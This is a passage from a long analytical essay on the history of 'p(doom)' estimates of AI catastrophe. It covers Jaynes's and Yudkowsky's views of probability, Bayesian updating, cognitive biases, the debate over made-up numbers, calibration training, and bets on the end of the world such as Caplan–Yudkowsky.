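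A one-in-a-thousand chance of error barely changes a figure like Bostrom's 25%, but arguments about future technology are much less secure than arguments in physics. If an argument gives a 10% risk, has an even chance of being sound, and would leave you at 2% if it failed, your probability should be 6%. The formula also limits how confident someone can be of disaster. If her argument implies 99.999999%, the top of Yampolskiy's range, but she sees a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw and would otherwise say 50%, her probability should be about 99.95%.

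### What LessWrong took from this work

The academic work and the blogs overlapped. Hanson and Yudkowsky both wrote chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 book that Bostrom co-edited. Ord and colleagues cited Yudkowsky's remark that nobody could run a lottery if we couldn't predict probabilities below one in a million. Yudkowsky objected, however, to inventing probabilities that small for collider disasters.

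LessWrong's members took the term "existential risk" from Bostrom. Tyler cited Rees's 50%, though only to mock it. The 2008 survey was discussed more seriously. One commenter posted its medians, 19% for all risks and 5% for AI, and regretted that nobody had asked the participants how likely AI was to arrive by 2100, because without that he couldn't work out the risk if someone builds it. Another commenter, probably Tyler judging by the spelling "p(DOOM)", objected that people who go to a conference on catastrophes are self-selected for high estimates. The first commenter partly answered this by pointing out that most of those attending were experts on other dangers, such as asteroids and nuclear weapons, and AI still made up more than a quarter of the median total. Somebody else suggested that the participants' estimates were high because they knew the most about the subject.

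People were already arguing about whose p(doom) to trust, and the published estimates gave them little help in deciding. Beard and colleagues noted that a few hours of training can teach most people to judge how uncertain they are, but few people who had published personal estimates of such risks said they had done any.

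## Why did rationalist writers want beliefs stated as probabilities?

Most of the reasons come from essays Yudkowsky wrote between 2006 and 2008. He thought anyone who is uncertain still expects some outcomes more than others, and that these expectations should follow the laws of probability. He also thought people's intuitions about enormous, unfamiliar dangers are especially poor. But he advised against making up numbers, and other rationalists disagreed with that advice.

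### Probability as a state of knowledge

Yudkowsky took his view of probability from E. T. Jaynes, a physicist at Washington University in St. Louis who had long opposed defining probability as a frequency. In *Probability Theory as Logic*, Jaynes (1990) described what he called the Mind Projection Fallacy, the mistake of treating something in your own head as a property of nature. For example, someone may go from "I don't know what causes this" to "nothing causes this".

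Jaynes gave the example of an experiment with ten trials. Before it starts, the probability of eight or more successes might be 0.46. If the first six trials produce only three successes, eight is no longer possible, and the 0.46 no longer matters to anyone who has seen the results. Jaynes concluded that probability theory applies to individual cases, and that scientists almost always need answers about them. If he was right, it makes sense to give a probability to an event that can happen only once, such as human extinction.

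In *Probability is in the Mind*, Yudkowsky asked how likely a coin is to land heads if you know it is biased but don't know which way. He would say 50%, because nothing he knows favours either side. Someone who thinks of probability as a physical tendency of the coin has to say that heads could have any probability except 50%. Yudkowsky then imagined a robot that watches a coin-flipping machine closely enough to predict its results with 90% accuracy. He thought it was a mistake to ask whether the real probability is 50% or 90%, because the robot just has more information than you do.

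His card example illustrates the same point. Someone draws two cards at random from a pack of four, the aces and twos of hearts and spades, so there are six possible hands. If she tells you that she has at least one ace, five hands remain possible, and the chance that she has both aces is 1 in 5. If you ask whether she has the ace of spades and she says yes, only three hands remain possible, and the chance is 1 in 3.

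On this view, the "actual value of p(DOOM)" that Tyler wrote about doesn't exist. Someone who has seen an AI company's unpublished safety tests could reasonably have a different p(doom) from someone who hasn't. But this doesn't make every number equally good. In *Probability is Subjectively Objective*, Yudkowsky said that Jaynes didn't think people could make up whatever starting probabilities they liked. Jaynes thought each state of information had one correct set.

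It's hard to see how to find the correct starting probability for AI catastrophe. A coin toss is easy because the two sides are alike as far as you know. If someone treats "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" as alike, she gets 50%. If she instead treats "extinction", "permanent dystopia" and "neither" as alike, she gets a 67% chance of catastrophe without learning anything new.

### Beliefs as expectations

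Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Making Beliefs Pay Rent (in Anticipated Experiences)* begins with two people arguing about whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody hears it. One means vibrations in the air, and the other means an experience in a brain. If they left a sound recorder by the tree, both would expect to hear the same thing on it. Yudkowsky thought people who can't find any difference in what they expect are probably arguing about words.

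Yudkowsky accepted beliefs about things we can't see, as long as they helped predict what we would observe. For example, if you understand gravity and know that a building is 120 metres high, you can predict that you will hear a bowling ball hit the ground about five seconds after you drop it from the roof. He said that beliefs like these "pay rent" because you can use them to work out what to expect. He contrasted them with the belief of a student who learns that a certain novelist is "retropositional" and can repeat this in an exam, but has no idea what it implies about the novels. Yudkowsky recommended asking what a belief rules out, because a belief that fits every possible outcome can't help you predict which one will happen.

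Most beliefs about the future don't strictly rule anything out, but stating them as probabilities shows how surprised someone should be by each outcome. "AI could do enormous damage" fits any future. A 70% chance of a trillion dollars of damage by 2070 also allows for both outcomes, but if the damage doesn't happen, someone who said 70% should be much more surprised than someone who said 5%.

A p(doom) by itself is hard to check against experience. If everyone dies, nobody will be left to see who was right, and if we survive, that won't refute anyone who said 10%. It is easier to check if the reasons behind it also imply something about earlier events, such as how often AI systems will seek power in ways their makers didn't intend. King's example of two people who agree about every outcome but report different p(doom)s resembles the argument about whether a tree makes a sound when it falls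 with nobody there to hear it.

In December 2006 Yudkowsky published an edited chat in which he and a friend discussed how many apples were on a tree that neither of them had seen. The friend thought the right answer was "I don't know", while Yudkowsky said 10 to 1,000. He thought it was fine to say "I don't know" to other people, especially those who might mistake an estimate for real knowledge of the tree. According to a one-line summary of the chat, in a list created by the LessWrong user steven0461, you can say "I don't know" but should still have a probability distribution, which describes how likely you think the different possible answers are.

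LessWrong's members discussed the chat again in *SEQ RERUN “I don’t know”*, part of a series revisiting Yudkowsky's old posts. One pointed out that the tree quite likely had no apples, which Yudkowsky's range left out. Another said that "I don't know" usefully tells people that you have no more information than they do, and that an estimate from someone equally ignorant only adds noise. A third thought "I don't know" would mislead people less than "55% sure", because many would react as though you had said 75%.

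These are good reasons to be careful about what one says in public, but they don't show that a person can avoid having expectations. Someone who says "I don't know" about AI catastrophe still has to decide whether to work on preventing it, fund that work or ignore the risk, and each choice makes sense only if the risk is within some range. She can be honest about her ignorance by giving a wide range of probabilities.

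### Updating, and why no credence should be 0 or 1

If beliefs are probabilities, Bayes' theorem gives the rule for changing them when evidence arrives. The rule is simplest in odds. Write H for a hypothesis and E for the evidence:

odds of H after E = odds of H before E × P(E given H) / P(E given not H)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Dividing the theorem for H by the theorem for not-H gives this form and cancels P(E), the overall probability of the evidence.

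Rationalists often taught the rule with a problem about breast cancer screening. Suppose 1% of women screened have cancer. The test is positive for 80% of women with cancer and for 9.6% of women without it. How likely is a woman who tests positive to have cancer?

The odds of disease before the test are 1 to 99. The likelihood ratio is 80/9.6, or about 8.3, so the odds after a positive result are 8.3 to 99, a probability of 7.8%. Most doctors say about 80%. They seem to notice that the test is good and forget how rare the disease is.

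Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). With base-10 logarithms, the woman starts at −2.00, the positive test adds 0.92, and she ends at about −1.07. A second positive test would add another 0.92 if its errors were independent of the first test's, raising her probability to 41%. A third would raise it to 85%.

| Probability | Odds in favour | Log-odds (base 10) |
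|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 to 1 | No finite value |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −2.00 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 0.95 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 2.00 |
| 99.9% | 999 to 1 | 3.00 |
| 99.9999% | 999,999 to 1 | 6.00 |
| 100% | 1 to 0 | No finite value |

The log-odds formula is undefined at 100%, where it requires dividing by zero, and at 0%, where it requires the logarithm of zero. Each piece of evidence moves a person a finite distance along the log-odds scale, so no finite amount of evidence can take her from an ordinary probability to certainty. Evidence couldn't bring her back from certainty either, because odds of zero stay at zero whatever she multiplies them by.

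Yudkowsky and other rationalists concluded that no credence should be exactly 0 or 1. This is advice about beliefs rather than a theorem, since ordinary probability theory gives logical truths a probability of 1. The advice is easy to follow, because someone can say 99.999999%, the top of Yampolskiy's range, instead of 100%. But to reach even odds, she would then need evidence about 100 million times more probable in a world that survives than in a doomed one. At 99.9%, the bottom of his range, the ratio would be about 1,000. At LeCun's end of the scale, someone at 0.01% would need a ratio of about 10,000 in the other direction. Log-odds tend to make it easier than percentages do to see how much these people are claiming to know.

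### Why intuition does badly with extinction

Yudkowsky (2006) applied this way of thinking to catastrophe in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* that he had drafted by August 2006. He reviewed the psychological research on errors of judgment and asked how each error might affect people who think about the end of the world.

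One such error is the conjunction fallacy, which means judging a detailed story more probable than one part of it. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about discrimination, to 88 undergraduates. Of these, 89% ranked "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "Linda is a bank teller". The first statement cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

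Professional forecasters made the same mistake. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second group gave higher probabilities.

People also misjudge the probability of combined events. They tend to overestimate the chance that seven events of 90% each will all happen, and underestimate the chance that at least one of seven events of 10% each will happen. If the events are independent, these chances are 48% and 52%. Yudkowsky pointed out that any one of many causes would be enough for extinction, including causes nobody has thought of. Safety often requires several things to all go right. For example, someone might say that nanotechnology is no threat because a UN commission will develop it first, keep it from everyone else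 and build a defence against every possible attack. If each of these has a 90% chance, the chance that all three go right is 73%.

The conjunction fallacy can push an estimate either way. People who have never listed the possible causes of extinction will probably put the total risk too low, while people whose p(doom) rests on one vivid story about an AI takeover may put it too high, because each detail makes the story more convincing but less likely. Writing down a probability for each step and multiplying them, as Carlsmith later did, shows how much each detail lowers the probability of the whole story.

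Scope neglect affects how much people care about a disaster rather than how probable they think it is. In one study, people said how much extra tax they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. On average they offered $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. The same thing happens with human lives. When researchers raised the stated risk from chlorinated drinking water by a factor of 600, the amount people would pay rose only by a factor of four, from $3.78 to $15.23.

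Stating a probability lets people calculate the size of a risk that they can't judge by feeling. With a world population of six billion, a 1% chance of extinction means 60 million expected deaths, which is Yudkowsky's figure for the deaths in the Second World War. Few people feel that a 1% chance of extinction is that bad. Yudkowsky suspected that thinking about extinction also puts people in a different frame of mind, so that someone who would never hurt a child says that perhaps humanity doesn't deserve to survive. He admitted that this was only his own observation.

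His chapter also gives strong reasons to distrust the numbers. In one experiment, people chose which of two causes of death was more common and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right 73% of the time. When they gave odds of a million to one or more, they were right 90% of the time, which is equivalent to odds of 9 to 1. Yudkowsky suggested that when an expert says "a million to one" without data or a well-tested model, the real figure is probably more like twenty to one, though he said this wasn't an exact conversion.

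He included himself. He had once said there was a 90% chance that someone would develop AI between 2005 and 2025, with the probability peaking in 2018. By 2006 this seemed to him "like complete gibberish", and he wondered where he had got the numbers.

Yudkowsky also warned readers not to use this research only on their opponents. He said every true but uncomfortable idea will look like some psychological error, so anyone who wants to accuse others of bias should first find the factual mistakes those people made. Tyler skipped that step when later explaining why people predict doom.

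### Yudkowsky's case against invented numbers

In 2008 Yudkowsky published *When (Not) to Use Probabilities*, a response to a talk about the Large Hadron Collider at that summer's Oxford conference on catastrophic risks. The speaker, whom he didn't name, had said there was at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that the collider's safety analysis was wrong and, if it was wrong, at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that the collider would destroy the world. Multiplying the two gives a risk of at least 1 in a million. *Probing the Improbable*, by Ord and colleagues, uses the same form of argument.

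Yudkowsky accepted the verbal argument that the analysis might be wrong and that nobody knows what would happen then. But he objected to the numbers, because the speaker had based them on vague feelings, without any numerical method. "Numbers should come from numbers," he wrote. Events that people's guts put at "one in a thousand" won't happen one time in a thousand, because gut feelings are not that well calibrated. He compared this to catching a ball. The laws of probability apply to the ball's flight, but a player who tried to calculate with them would do worse than one who just ran and caught it.

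He thought the invented figures also did harm. They made shaky reasoning seem authoritative, and they drew attention to one machine and away from the consequences of applying the same rule to every experiment. They also made it seem that another physics paper might change the answer, whereas he put "a probability of 75%" on the speaker giving the same numbers whatever the physicists had published.

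Instead, Yudkowsky proposed to debate whether, as a general rule, we should ban physics experiments whenever we can't be absolutely certain of the arguments that they are safe. He expected this question to make people think about how past experiments had turned out and about the rule's drawbacks.

He feared the one-in-a-million doomsday lottery more than the collider, and accepted that his approach left him inconsistent about the two. He refused to fix this by changing one of the numbers. He compared that to scribbling on two conflicting maps until they match, which would make them consistent but no more accurate. He preferred to write "maybe" and "probably", and thought it would look silly to replace them with "40%" and "70%".

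Some of this is convincing, but he went too far about the physics papers. As he said, no paper can remove the possibility of a mistake, but a paper can make one less likely. If physicists found a second safety argument, independent of the first and just as reliable, the chance that both were wrong would be one in a million rather than one in a thousand. With his other figure unchanged, the risk would fall to one in a billion.

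Even an invented number can be of some use. The 75% was presumably a joke, but one reader said it helped because he would otherwise have assumed that Yudkowsky felt more strongly.

Robin Hanson disagreed with the essay outright. He commented that most reasoning about society doesn't start from numbers, so Yudkowsky's rule would forbid putting numbers on most of it. Hanson advised people to pick a number out of the air and then revise it at the slightest sign that it didn't fit their other numbers. Being forced to do this could expose errors that would go unnoticed in words. The biggest problem he saw was anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to one's starting number.

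Yudkowsky's 2006 chapter suggests that this problem is serious. In a classic experiment, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median answer was 25% for those who saw 10 and 45% for those who saw 65, although they knew the wheel had nothing to do with the question. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the effect. If a random number can shift people's estimates, the first p(doom) someone hears from a person she respects could easily shift hers too.

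### Alexander's case for them

The best-known defence of made-up numbers came five years later. Alexander (2013), in *If It's Worth Doing, It's Worth Doing With Made-Up Statistics*, began with a class at the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that taught reasoning skills. The teacher asked a student to suppose that his computer had a 5% chance of breaking down in any month. The student refused, because he had no idea whether it would break and any number would be made up.

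Alexander answered that the 5% still carries the information that computers don't usually break in a given month. Even if the real figure is 20%, he said, 5% is better than a random number between 0 and 100. This holds under the Brier score, on which lower is better. If the real chance is 20%, a forecaster who says 5% would average a score of 0.18, and one who picks a random number would average 0.33.

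Hardly anyone chooses between a guess and a random number, though. Alexander recognised that a serious critic would compare the made-up number with ordinary judgment, and he replied with the breast cancer problem. Its figures support his view that a doctor who can't remember how common the disease is would do better to put her guess into Bayes' theorem than to trust her intuition, as long as the guess is off by less than a factor of ten.

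| Doctor's guess at how common the cancer is | Probability of cancer after a positive test |
|---|---|
| 0.1% (ten times too low) | 0.8% |
| 1% (correct) | 7.8% |
| 10% (ten times too high) | 48% |
| No calculation, only intuition | About 80% |

Even the worst of these guesses leads to a better answer than the typical doctor's intuition.

Alexander also thought that numbers make it harder to cheat. People who excuse a war under one president and condemn it under another would find this harder if they had to state how much suffering the war causes before they knew what the question would be. He still wanted people to use intuition, because a calculation with made-up numbers can lead someone to give everything she owns to a crazy cult if the cult promises a reward large enough to outweigh any small probability she assigns to it. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, and intuition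 is good at rejecting such offers. He recommended the calculation as a second opinion, since it lacks common sense but avoids our usual biases.

### Which argument holds for a one-off event without data?

Yudkowsky and Alexander disagreed less than the titles of their essays suggest. Yudkowsky mainly objected to inventing a number, calculating with it and then adopting the result as a final belief or decision. Alexander didn't recommend that either. Yudkowsky also agreed that numbers can expose inconsistencies and the conjunction fallacy. They disagreed about whether a guess with no numerical basis is worth writing down.

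Alexander has the better argument if the purpose is to tell other people what you think. "Maybe" can mean 5% or 60%, and listeners can't tell which. A made-up percentage is at least an accurate report of a vague belief, as long as people don't mistake it for a measurement.

Alexander's argument is weaker if the goal is to estimate the size of the risk. In the breast cancer problem, the doctor guesses only one number, because researchers have measured the others. For AI catastrophe, a forecaster has to guess all of them, and the errors can multiply. Alexander also mentioned that simple medical formulas had started as toys and ended up better than doctors' judgment. But people could improve those formulas by checking them against what happened to patients, and there is no such record for AI catastrophe.

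Whether an invented number should influence a decision depends on how wrong it could be before the decision changed. If each of the speaker's two figures for the collider could be ten times too high or too low, the risk is anywhere between one in 100 million and one in 10,000. With 6.5 billion people alive, that is between 65 and 650,000 expected deaths. Ord and colleagues considered someone who would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the collider. That limit falls within the range, so the calculation doesn't show whether the risk is acceptable to that person. Yudkowsky's scepticism seems right in this case, particularly since the experiments on overconfidence found people least reliable when they gave extreme odds.

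If someone guesses a 5% chance that AI will kill everyone, and she could be wrong by a factor of ten, the true figure is between 0.5% and 50%. With eight billion people, even the low end means 40 million expected deaths, so she can still conclude that the problem deserves serious research. Her guess is much less help in deciding whether to stop AI development, which could be reasonable at 50% and unreasonable at 0.5%. If she might be wrong by a factor of a million, the low end falls to 400 expected deaths, and even the case for research is no longer obvious. Many sceptics think that guesses about AI could be this far off, and Alexander's essay doesn't show that they couldn't.

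Yudkowsky's alternative has the same difficulty. For the collider, there is a fairly natural general rule to debate, because physicists have run many experiments. For AI, the answer depends on which rule one chooses. A rule about new technologies can draw on thousands of past cases, none of which ended in extinction. But if the rule is about creating something more intelligent than people, there are no past cases, so whoever applies it has to guess.

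## How did calibration exercises and betting make people state numbers, and do they work for catastrophe?

Bets and calibration exercises make it hard to stay vague, because you have to agree to odds to accept a bet, and in a calibration exercise you have to write down a percentage before you see the answer. The rationalists got the habit of betting mainly from Hanson and the habit of doing calibration exercises from research on overconfidence. Both practices work reasonably well for elections and trivia, but much less well for human extinction.

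### Hanson's market in ideas

Hanson was promoting bets 16 years before Overcoming Bias started. In *Could Gambling Save Science* (1990), he complained that universities reward researchers for being popular and eloquent rather than right. He proposed "idea futures", a market in which anyone could bet on how a scientific controversy would turn out.

In his simplest example, a bank takes $10 and issues two coupons, one that pays $10 if it rains on Monday and one that pays $10 if it doesn't. The bank runs no risk because it will pay out on exactly one coupon. People then trade the coupons, and if the rain coupon sells for $3.20, that price implies a 32% chance of rain. Anyone who thinks rain is more likely than that expects to profit by buying, which pushes the price up.

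Hanson imagined how such a market could have helped Alfred Wegener, who published his theory of continental drift in 1915 and died an outcast in 1930, decades before geologists accepted it. Wegener could have offered a small bet at odds of 1 to 4, in effect claiming at least a 20% chance that he was right. His critics would have had to let that figure stand or risk enough money to move it closer to "impossible", because ignoring or mocking him wouldn't have changed it.

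Hanson quoted an early precedent for the idea, a challenge from about 1651 in which physicians whom the medical schools had shut out bet 300 florins against their rivals. They offered to divide several hundred poor patients by lot, treat half each and count the funerals. Hanson later found a closer precedent, which he described in the Overcoming Bias post *Leamer’s 1986 Idea Futures Proposal*. The economist Edward Leamer had suggested that journals publish betting prices on questions that research could decide.

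Gambling laws kept Hanson from opening a market with real money. According to Ars Electronica's *Idea Futures*, he designed a board game and an email game, and had turned to other projects when a discussion group in Calgary came across one of his articles in 1994. Its members built a web version with play money and announced it to the Extropians, a mailing list for technological optimists. The market had about 30 users after a month and more than 600 by April 1995. The Times of India (1998) reported that it took the name Foresight Exchange in the autumn of 1996. When Hanson started blogging a decade later, he had spent years telling people to attach odds to their opinions.

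### What it meant to refuse a bet

Hanson wanted academics to "put up or shut up" by backing their claims with at least a token bet. He exempted people who were only suggesting an interesting idea, but he thought everyone else could afford to risk $10 a year, which would be enough to build a public record. In his view, people who feared what their record would show perhaps shouldn't act so opinionated.

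His colleague Alex Tabarrok supplied the slogan in Marginal Revolution's *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (2012). Nate Silver, a forecaster who wrote for the New York Times, had offered a bet to a critic of his election model, which put the odds of Barack Obama's re-election at between 3 and 4 to 1. The newspaper's public editor thought the bet would help critics paint Silver as a partisan. Tabarrok replied that if Silver believed his model, he should be willing to take either side at those odds, so a coin toss could decide which candidate he backed. Tabarrok also suggested that the Times bet part of Silver's salary on a randomly chosen side and not tell him which until after the election.

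Suppose a pundit says 80% but believes 50%. If she bets at the 4-to-1 odds that 80% implies, she risks $4 to win $1 and expects to lose $1.50 per bet, which is the "tax" on bluffing. If she believed 80%, she would expect to break even.

LessWrong turned this into something close to a rule. Its page on betting says that if someone offers you a bet, you should generally either take it, because you expect to make money, or change your belief until the bet no longer looks profitable. The page allows exceptions, such as doubt that the other person will pay.

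For example, one commenter on Overcoming Bias gave Hillary Clinton a 99% chance of winning the 2016 election. A second commenter offered a bet in which he would pay the first $10 if she won, and the first would pay him $1,000 if Donald Trump won. The first commenter reasonably refused, because at 99% he would only roughly break even. The second then lowered the $1,000 to $500. At 99%, the first commenter's expected gain was now almost $5, but he refused again, and the second concluded that he didn't believe his own number.

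Bryan Caplan, another economist at George Mason, went further in a post on Econlib (2016). He used to think that people who bet were fools, but he credited Hanson with changing his mind and wrote, "Now I think people who don't bet are knaves."

This is too harsh, because people have many reasons to refuse. A critic on Econlib compared such challenges to boys daring Freddy to pull Mary's ponytail and calling him a coward when he won't, although he may simply be kind. One of Caplan's readers mentioned risk aversion. A commenter on Econlib (2013) pointed out that in September 2012, even someone who expected Mitt Romney to win had no reason to accept an even-money bet on him, because betting markets offered better odds. Hanson advised people to decline odd bets from strangers, even ones that look impossible to lose, since the offer suggests that the stranger knows something.

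In the Overcoming Bias post *Why Do Bets Look Bad?*, Hanson also asked why offering a bet makes a poor impression in so many circles. One of his answers was that people often talk to show off their wit and loyalties, so someone who offers a bet seems to care too much about whether a claim is true. Rationalists were unusual in admiring people who cared that much.

Members of LessWrong did bet, and the site keeps a register of their bets. It includes $50 on whether a political attack would kill ten or more people in the United States in 2010, and $25 on the Higgs boson. Yudkowsky bet that physicists wouldn't have firm evidence of the particle by 2014, and he lost.

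### Practising with percentages

People bet too rarely to show whether the things they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time. Testing that takes many questions with known answers. The research behind calibration exercises found that most people do badly at first. Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked people general-knowledge questions and had them give a range for each answer that they were 98% sure contained the truth. Only 2% of the true answers should have fallen outside the ranges, but 42.6% did.

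Experts can do just as badly. In another experiment, seven well-known engineers estimated how high an embankment could get before the clay under it failed. Each gave a range that was supposed to have a 50% chance of containing the right height, but none of the ranges contained it.

Training improved calibration, though not enough. Alpert and Raiffa gave a new group a first set of questions, told them their scores and explained calibration at length. The share of true answers outside their 98% ranges fell from 34% to 19%, but it should have been 2%.

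Rationalists tried several ways to get the same kind of feedback. PredictionBook, a website opened in 2008, let anyone post a prediction with a date and a probability. Other users could add their own probabilities, and after the date passed, someone marked the prediction right or wrong. The site then showed how well calibrated each user was. Users chose their own questions, so a good record could come from skill or from predicting easy things.

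LessWrong's surveys, which also asked about catastrophe, tested the calibration of all respondents. One survey asked what year Isaac Newton published his *Principia* (1687), and then for the probability that the respondent's answer was within 15 years of the correct one. Respondents were generally overconfident on such questions, even though many had read a good deal about overconfidence.

However, a single question is a poor test of calibration. If most people share a mistaken idea of when Newton lived, they will all look overconfident, and an easier question might make the same people look underconfident. The experiment with the engineers has the same weakness, because all seven judged the same embankment.

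The Center for Applied Rationality used a computer game, the credence game, to train calibration. The game asks a long series of questions with two possible answers. The player picks one and states the probability p, from 50% to 99%, that it is right. She gets 100 × log₂(2p) points for a right answer and 100 × log₂(2(1 − p)) for a wrong one. This is the logarithmic score, adjusted so that an answer given at 50% earns zero points.

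| Stated confidence | Points if right | Points if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 26 | −32 |
| 70% | 49 | −74 |
| 80% | 68 | −132 |
| 90% | 85 | −232 |
| 99% | 99 | −564 |

In the experiment on causes of death, people who gave odds of 100 to 1 were right 73% of the time. In this game, someone with that accuracy would lose about 80 points per question by claiming 99% and gain about 16 by claiming 70%, so players quickly learn how much they can lose by claiming to be almost certain.

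But the game stops at 99%, and small probabilities are very hard to practise. Suppose someone makes 1,000 claims and gives each a one-in-10,000 chance of being wrong. If she is right about that chance, she has a 90% chance of making no mistakes. If her real error rate is ten times higher, she still has a 37% chance of making none. Someone whose p(doom) is 0.01% would need tens of thousands of settled questions to find out how often the things she gives that probability actually happen.

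### Why extinction defeats both tools

Nobody can build a track record of predicting human extinction, because it can happen only once. Forecasting it every year wouldn't help, because only survivors could check the record.

Scoring rules also fail for forecasts of extinction. Suppose a forecaster gives extinction by 2100 a probability of q. If humanity survives, her Brier score is q². If it doesn't, nobody will be there to score her. Lower scores are better, so a rule that rewards honest forecasts of rain rewards her for setting q = 0, whatever she believes. The logarithmic rule has the same defect.

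An ordinary bet on extinction fails because the winner can't collect. Hanson saw this in 1990, when he wrote that probably few people would bet on nuclear war destroying most of civilisation, even though many would like the insurance. He noticed a similar problem with good outcomes, since few would bet that technology will soon make everyone too rich to care about money, even if they believed it. Tabarrok's tax also fails, because anyone who bets on extinction in the usual way can only lose, so an honest pessimist pays as much as a bluffer.

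LessWrong members looked for substitutes. In *Bets on an Extreme Future*, Joshua Fox announced a bet with Hanson on whether the first AI to dominate humans would be a copy of human brains or something built from scratch. The $3,000 stake would grow with the stock market. They could agree on this bet because it doesn't depend on whether people survive, but the winner can collect only if he is alive and money still matters.

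Fox also discussed less direct bets. Hanson had suggested a market in tickets to a survival shelter, whose price should rise with the risk of an apocalypse. Fox admitted that it would cover only disasters that a shelter can protect against. He would have liked to bet on milestones too, such as SIAI's budget passing $500,000 a year, but someone could predict those perfectly without knowing whether AI is dangerous. He also thought people could bet on how others will bet later, when the event is closer. This works only if later bettors know more and still have a way to bet honestly. How people live doesn't reveal much about their beliefs either, because someone who doesn't save for retirement may expect extinction, expect utopia, or have trouble saving.

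On Overcoming Bias, Yudkowsky instead suggested paying the pessimist first. Suppose you expect the apocalypse in 2020 and I expect it in 2030. I give you an ounce of gold a year from 2010 to 2020, and after that you give me two ounces a year until 2030. If you are right, you will have received the gold while you could still spend it.

Hanson answered that such a market would only reproduce interest rates. People who agree to take money now and repay more later may think they will never have to repay, or they may want the money sooner, and the two motives are very hard to separate. Yudkowsky accepted the objection and, as Fox noted, gave up the idea, but in 2017 he made a bet with the same structure.

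### The Caplan–Yudkowsky bet

In January 2017, Caplan announced the terms of a bet with Yudkowsky (Caplan 2017). Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 at once. Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI not aligned with human interests hasn't ended the world before 1 January 2030.

To find the credence at which Yudkowsky breaks even, let p be his probability that AI ends the world in time, and let r be the yearly interest rate after inflation. He has $100 now and a probability of 1 − p of owing $200 in 13 years. A payment of $200 in 13 years is worth 200/(1 + r)¹³ today, so he breaks even when

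100 = (1 − p) × 200/(1 + r)¹³, which gives p = 1 − (1 + r)¹³/2

| Interest rate after inflation | What $100 grows to in 13 years | Yudkowsky's break-even credence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100 | 50% |
| 1% | $114 | 43% |
| 2% | $129 | 35% |
| 4% | $167 | 17% |
| 5.5% | $201 | About 0% |

If the rate is 2%, the bet is good for Yudkowsky if his credence is above 35% and for Caplan if his is below that. So we can't tell from Caplan's acceptance whether he thinks the chance is 30% or one in a million. He called the worry fanciful, and saw himself as betting mainly that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%.

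Yudkowsky's acceptance is no easier to interpret. The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody has to repay a mortgage either if the world ends. If Yudkowsky could have borrowed $100 at 2% after inflation, he would have owed $129 instead of $200 if the world survived, and nothing in either case if it didn't. The loan would have been better for him unless he was certain of doom. A committed pessimist with good credit would therefore do better to borrow from a bank. Someone who could borrow only at 10% might accept the bet without fearing AI at all.

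Yudkowsky could profit from another of his bets on the LessWrong register even if he were certain to lose it. In 2012 a member called MixedNuts bet $100 against Yudkowsky's $200, adjusted for inflation, that the world in 2112 would still be much as it is, with ordinary human bodies, disease and old age. If MixedNuts paid at the start, as the wording suggests, Yudkowsky got a hundred-year loan at about 0.7% a year. Invested at 2%, the $100 would grow to $724, so he or his heirs could repay the $200 and keep the rest.

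A prepaid bet would be somewhat more informative if it gave the optimist better odds. If Yudkowsky had promised $1,000 instead of $200, he would have needed a credence of about 87% at a 2% rate. But that bet would be the same as borrowing at about 19% a year after inflation, and people who expect to live to old age sometimes borrow on similar terms.

Caplan's readers also raised the risk that he wouldn't get paid. One thought the main question was whether both men or their estates would remember the bet and bother to settle it. Another expected Yudkowsky's likelihood of paying to depend on how the danger from AI developed. A 10% chance of not being paid if the world survives would lower the probability of catastrophe at which Caplan breaks even from 35% to 28%.

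Yudkowsky said his bet with Caplan wasn't necessarily a strong statement of belief. He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each in 2016, one against the Go program AlphaGo and one against Trump, while Caplan had won all of his. Yudkowsky said he had asked for the new bet to exploit Caplan's "amazing bet-winning ability" on behalf of the world. He added that people might still draw conclusions from his choice, since he felt intuitively that survival until 2030 was the most he could reasonably ask for.

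The bet made the two men spell out what they meant by the end of the world. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still on the Earth's surface, even if AI has taken control of everything else, or if someone who controls an AI uses it to end the world on purpose. Both outcomes would be existential catastrophes under Ord's definition. Christiano expected that in about half of AI takeovers, most people would still be alive ten years later, and Caplan would win in all of those cases. The bet also covers only the years before 2030, and someone with a p(doom) of 90% for this century might give only 5% for that period.

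An earlier bet on the register comes closer to measuring a belief about dangerous AI. In 2008 a commenter called Unknown paid Yudkowsky $10. Yudkowsky owes $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone builds a superintelligent AI without paying any attention to making it friendly and the world doesn't end. Ignoring interest, he breaks even if the chance of that outcome is 1%. If he thought it 50% likely that someone would build such an AI, he had to be at least 98% sure that it would end the world to break even. With 2% annual interest and repayment after 30 years, he would still have to be about 96% sure. People now often want this kind of conditional probability from a p(doom). But $10 is a trivial sum, and the result depends heavily on how likely he thought it was that anyone would build the AI, which Unknown later called the main issue in the bet.

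In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan reports making another bet on the same terms with Greg Colbourn, who accepted $250 and will owe $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world is still here in 2030.

### Does skill on other questions carry over to doom?

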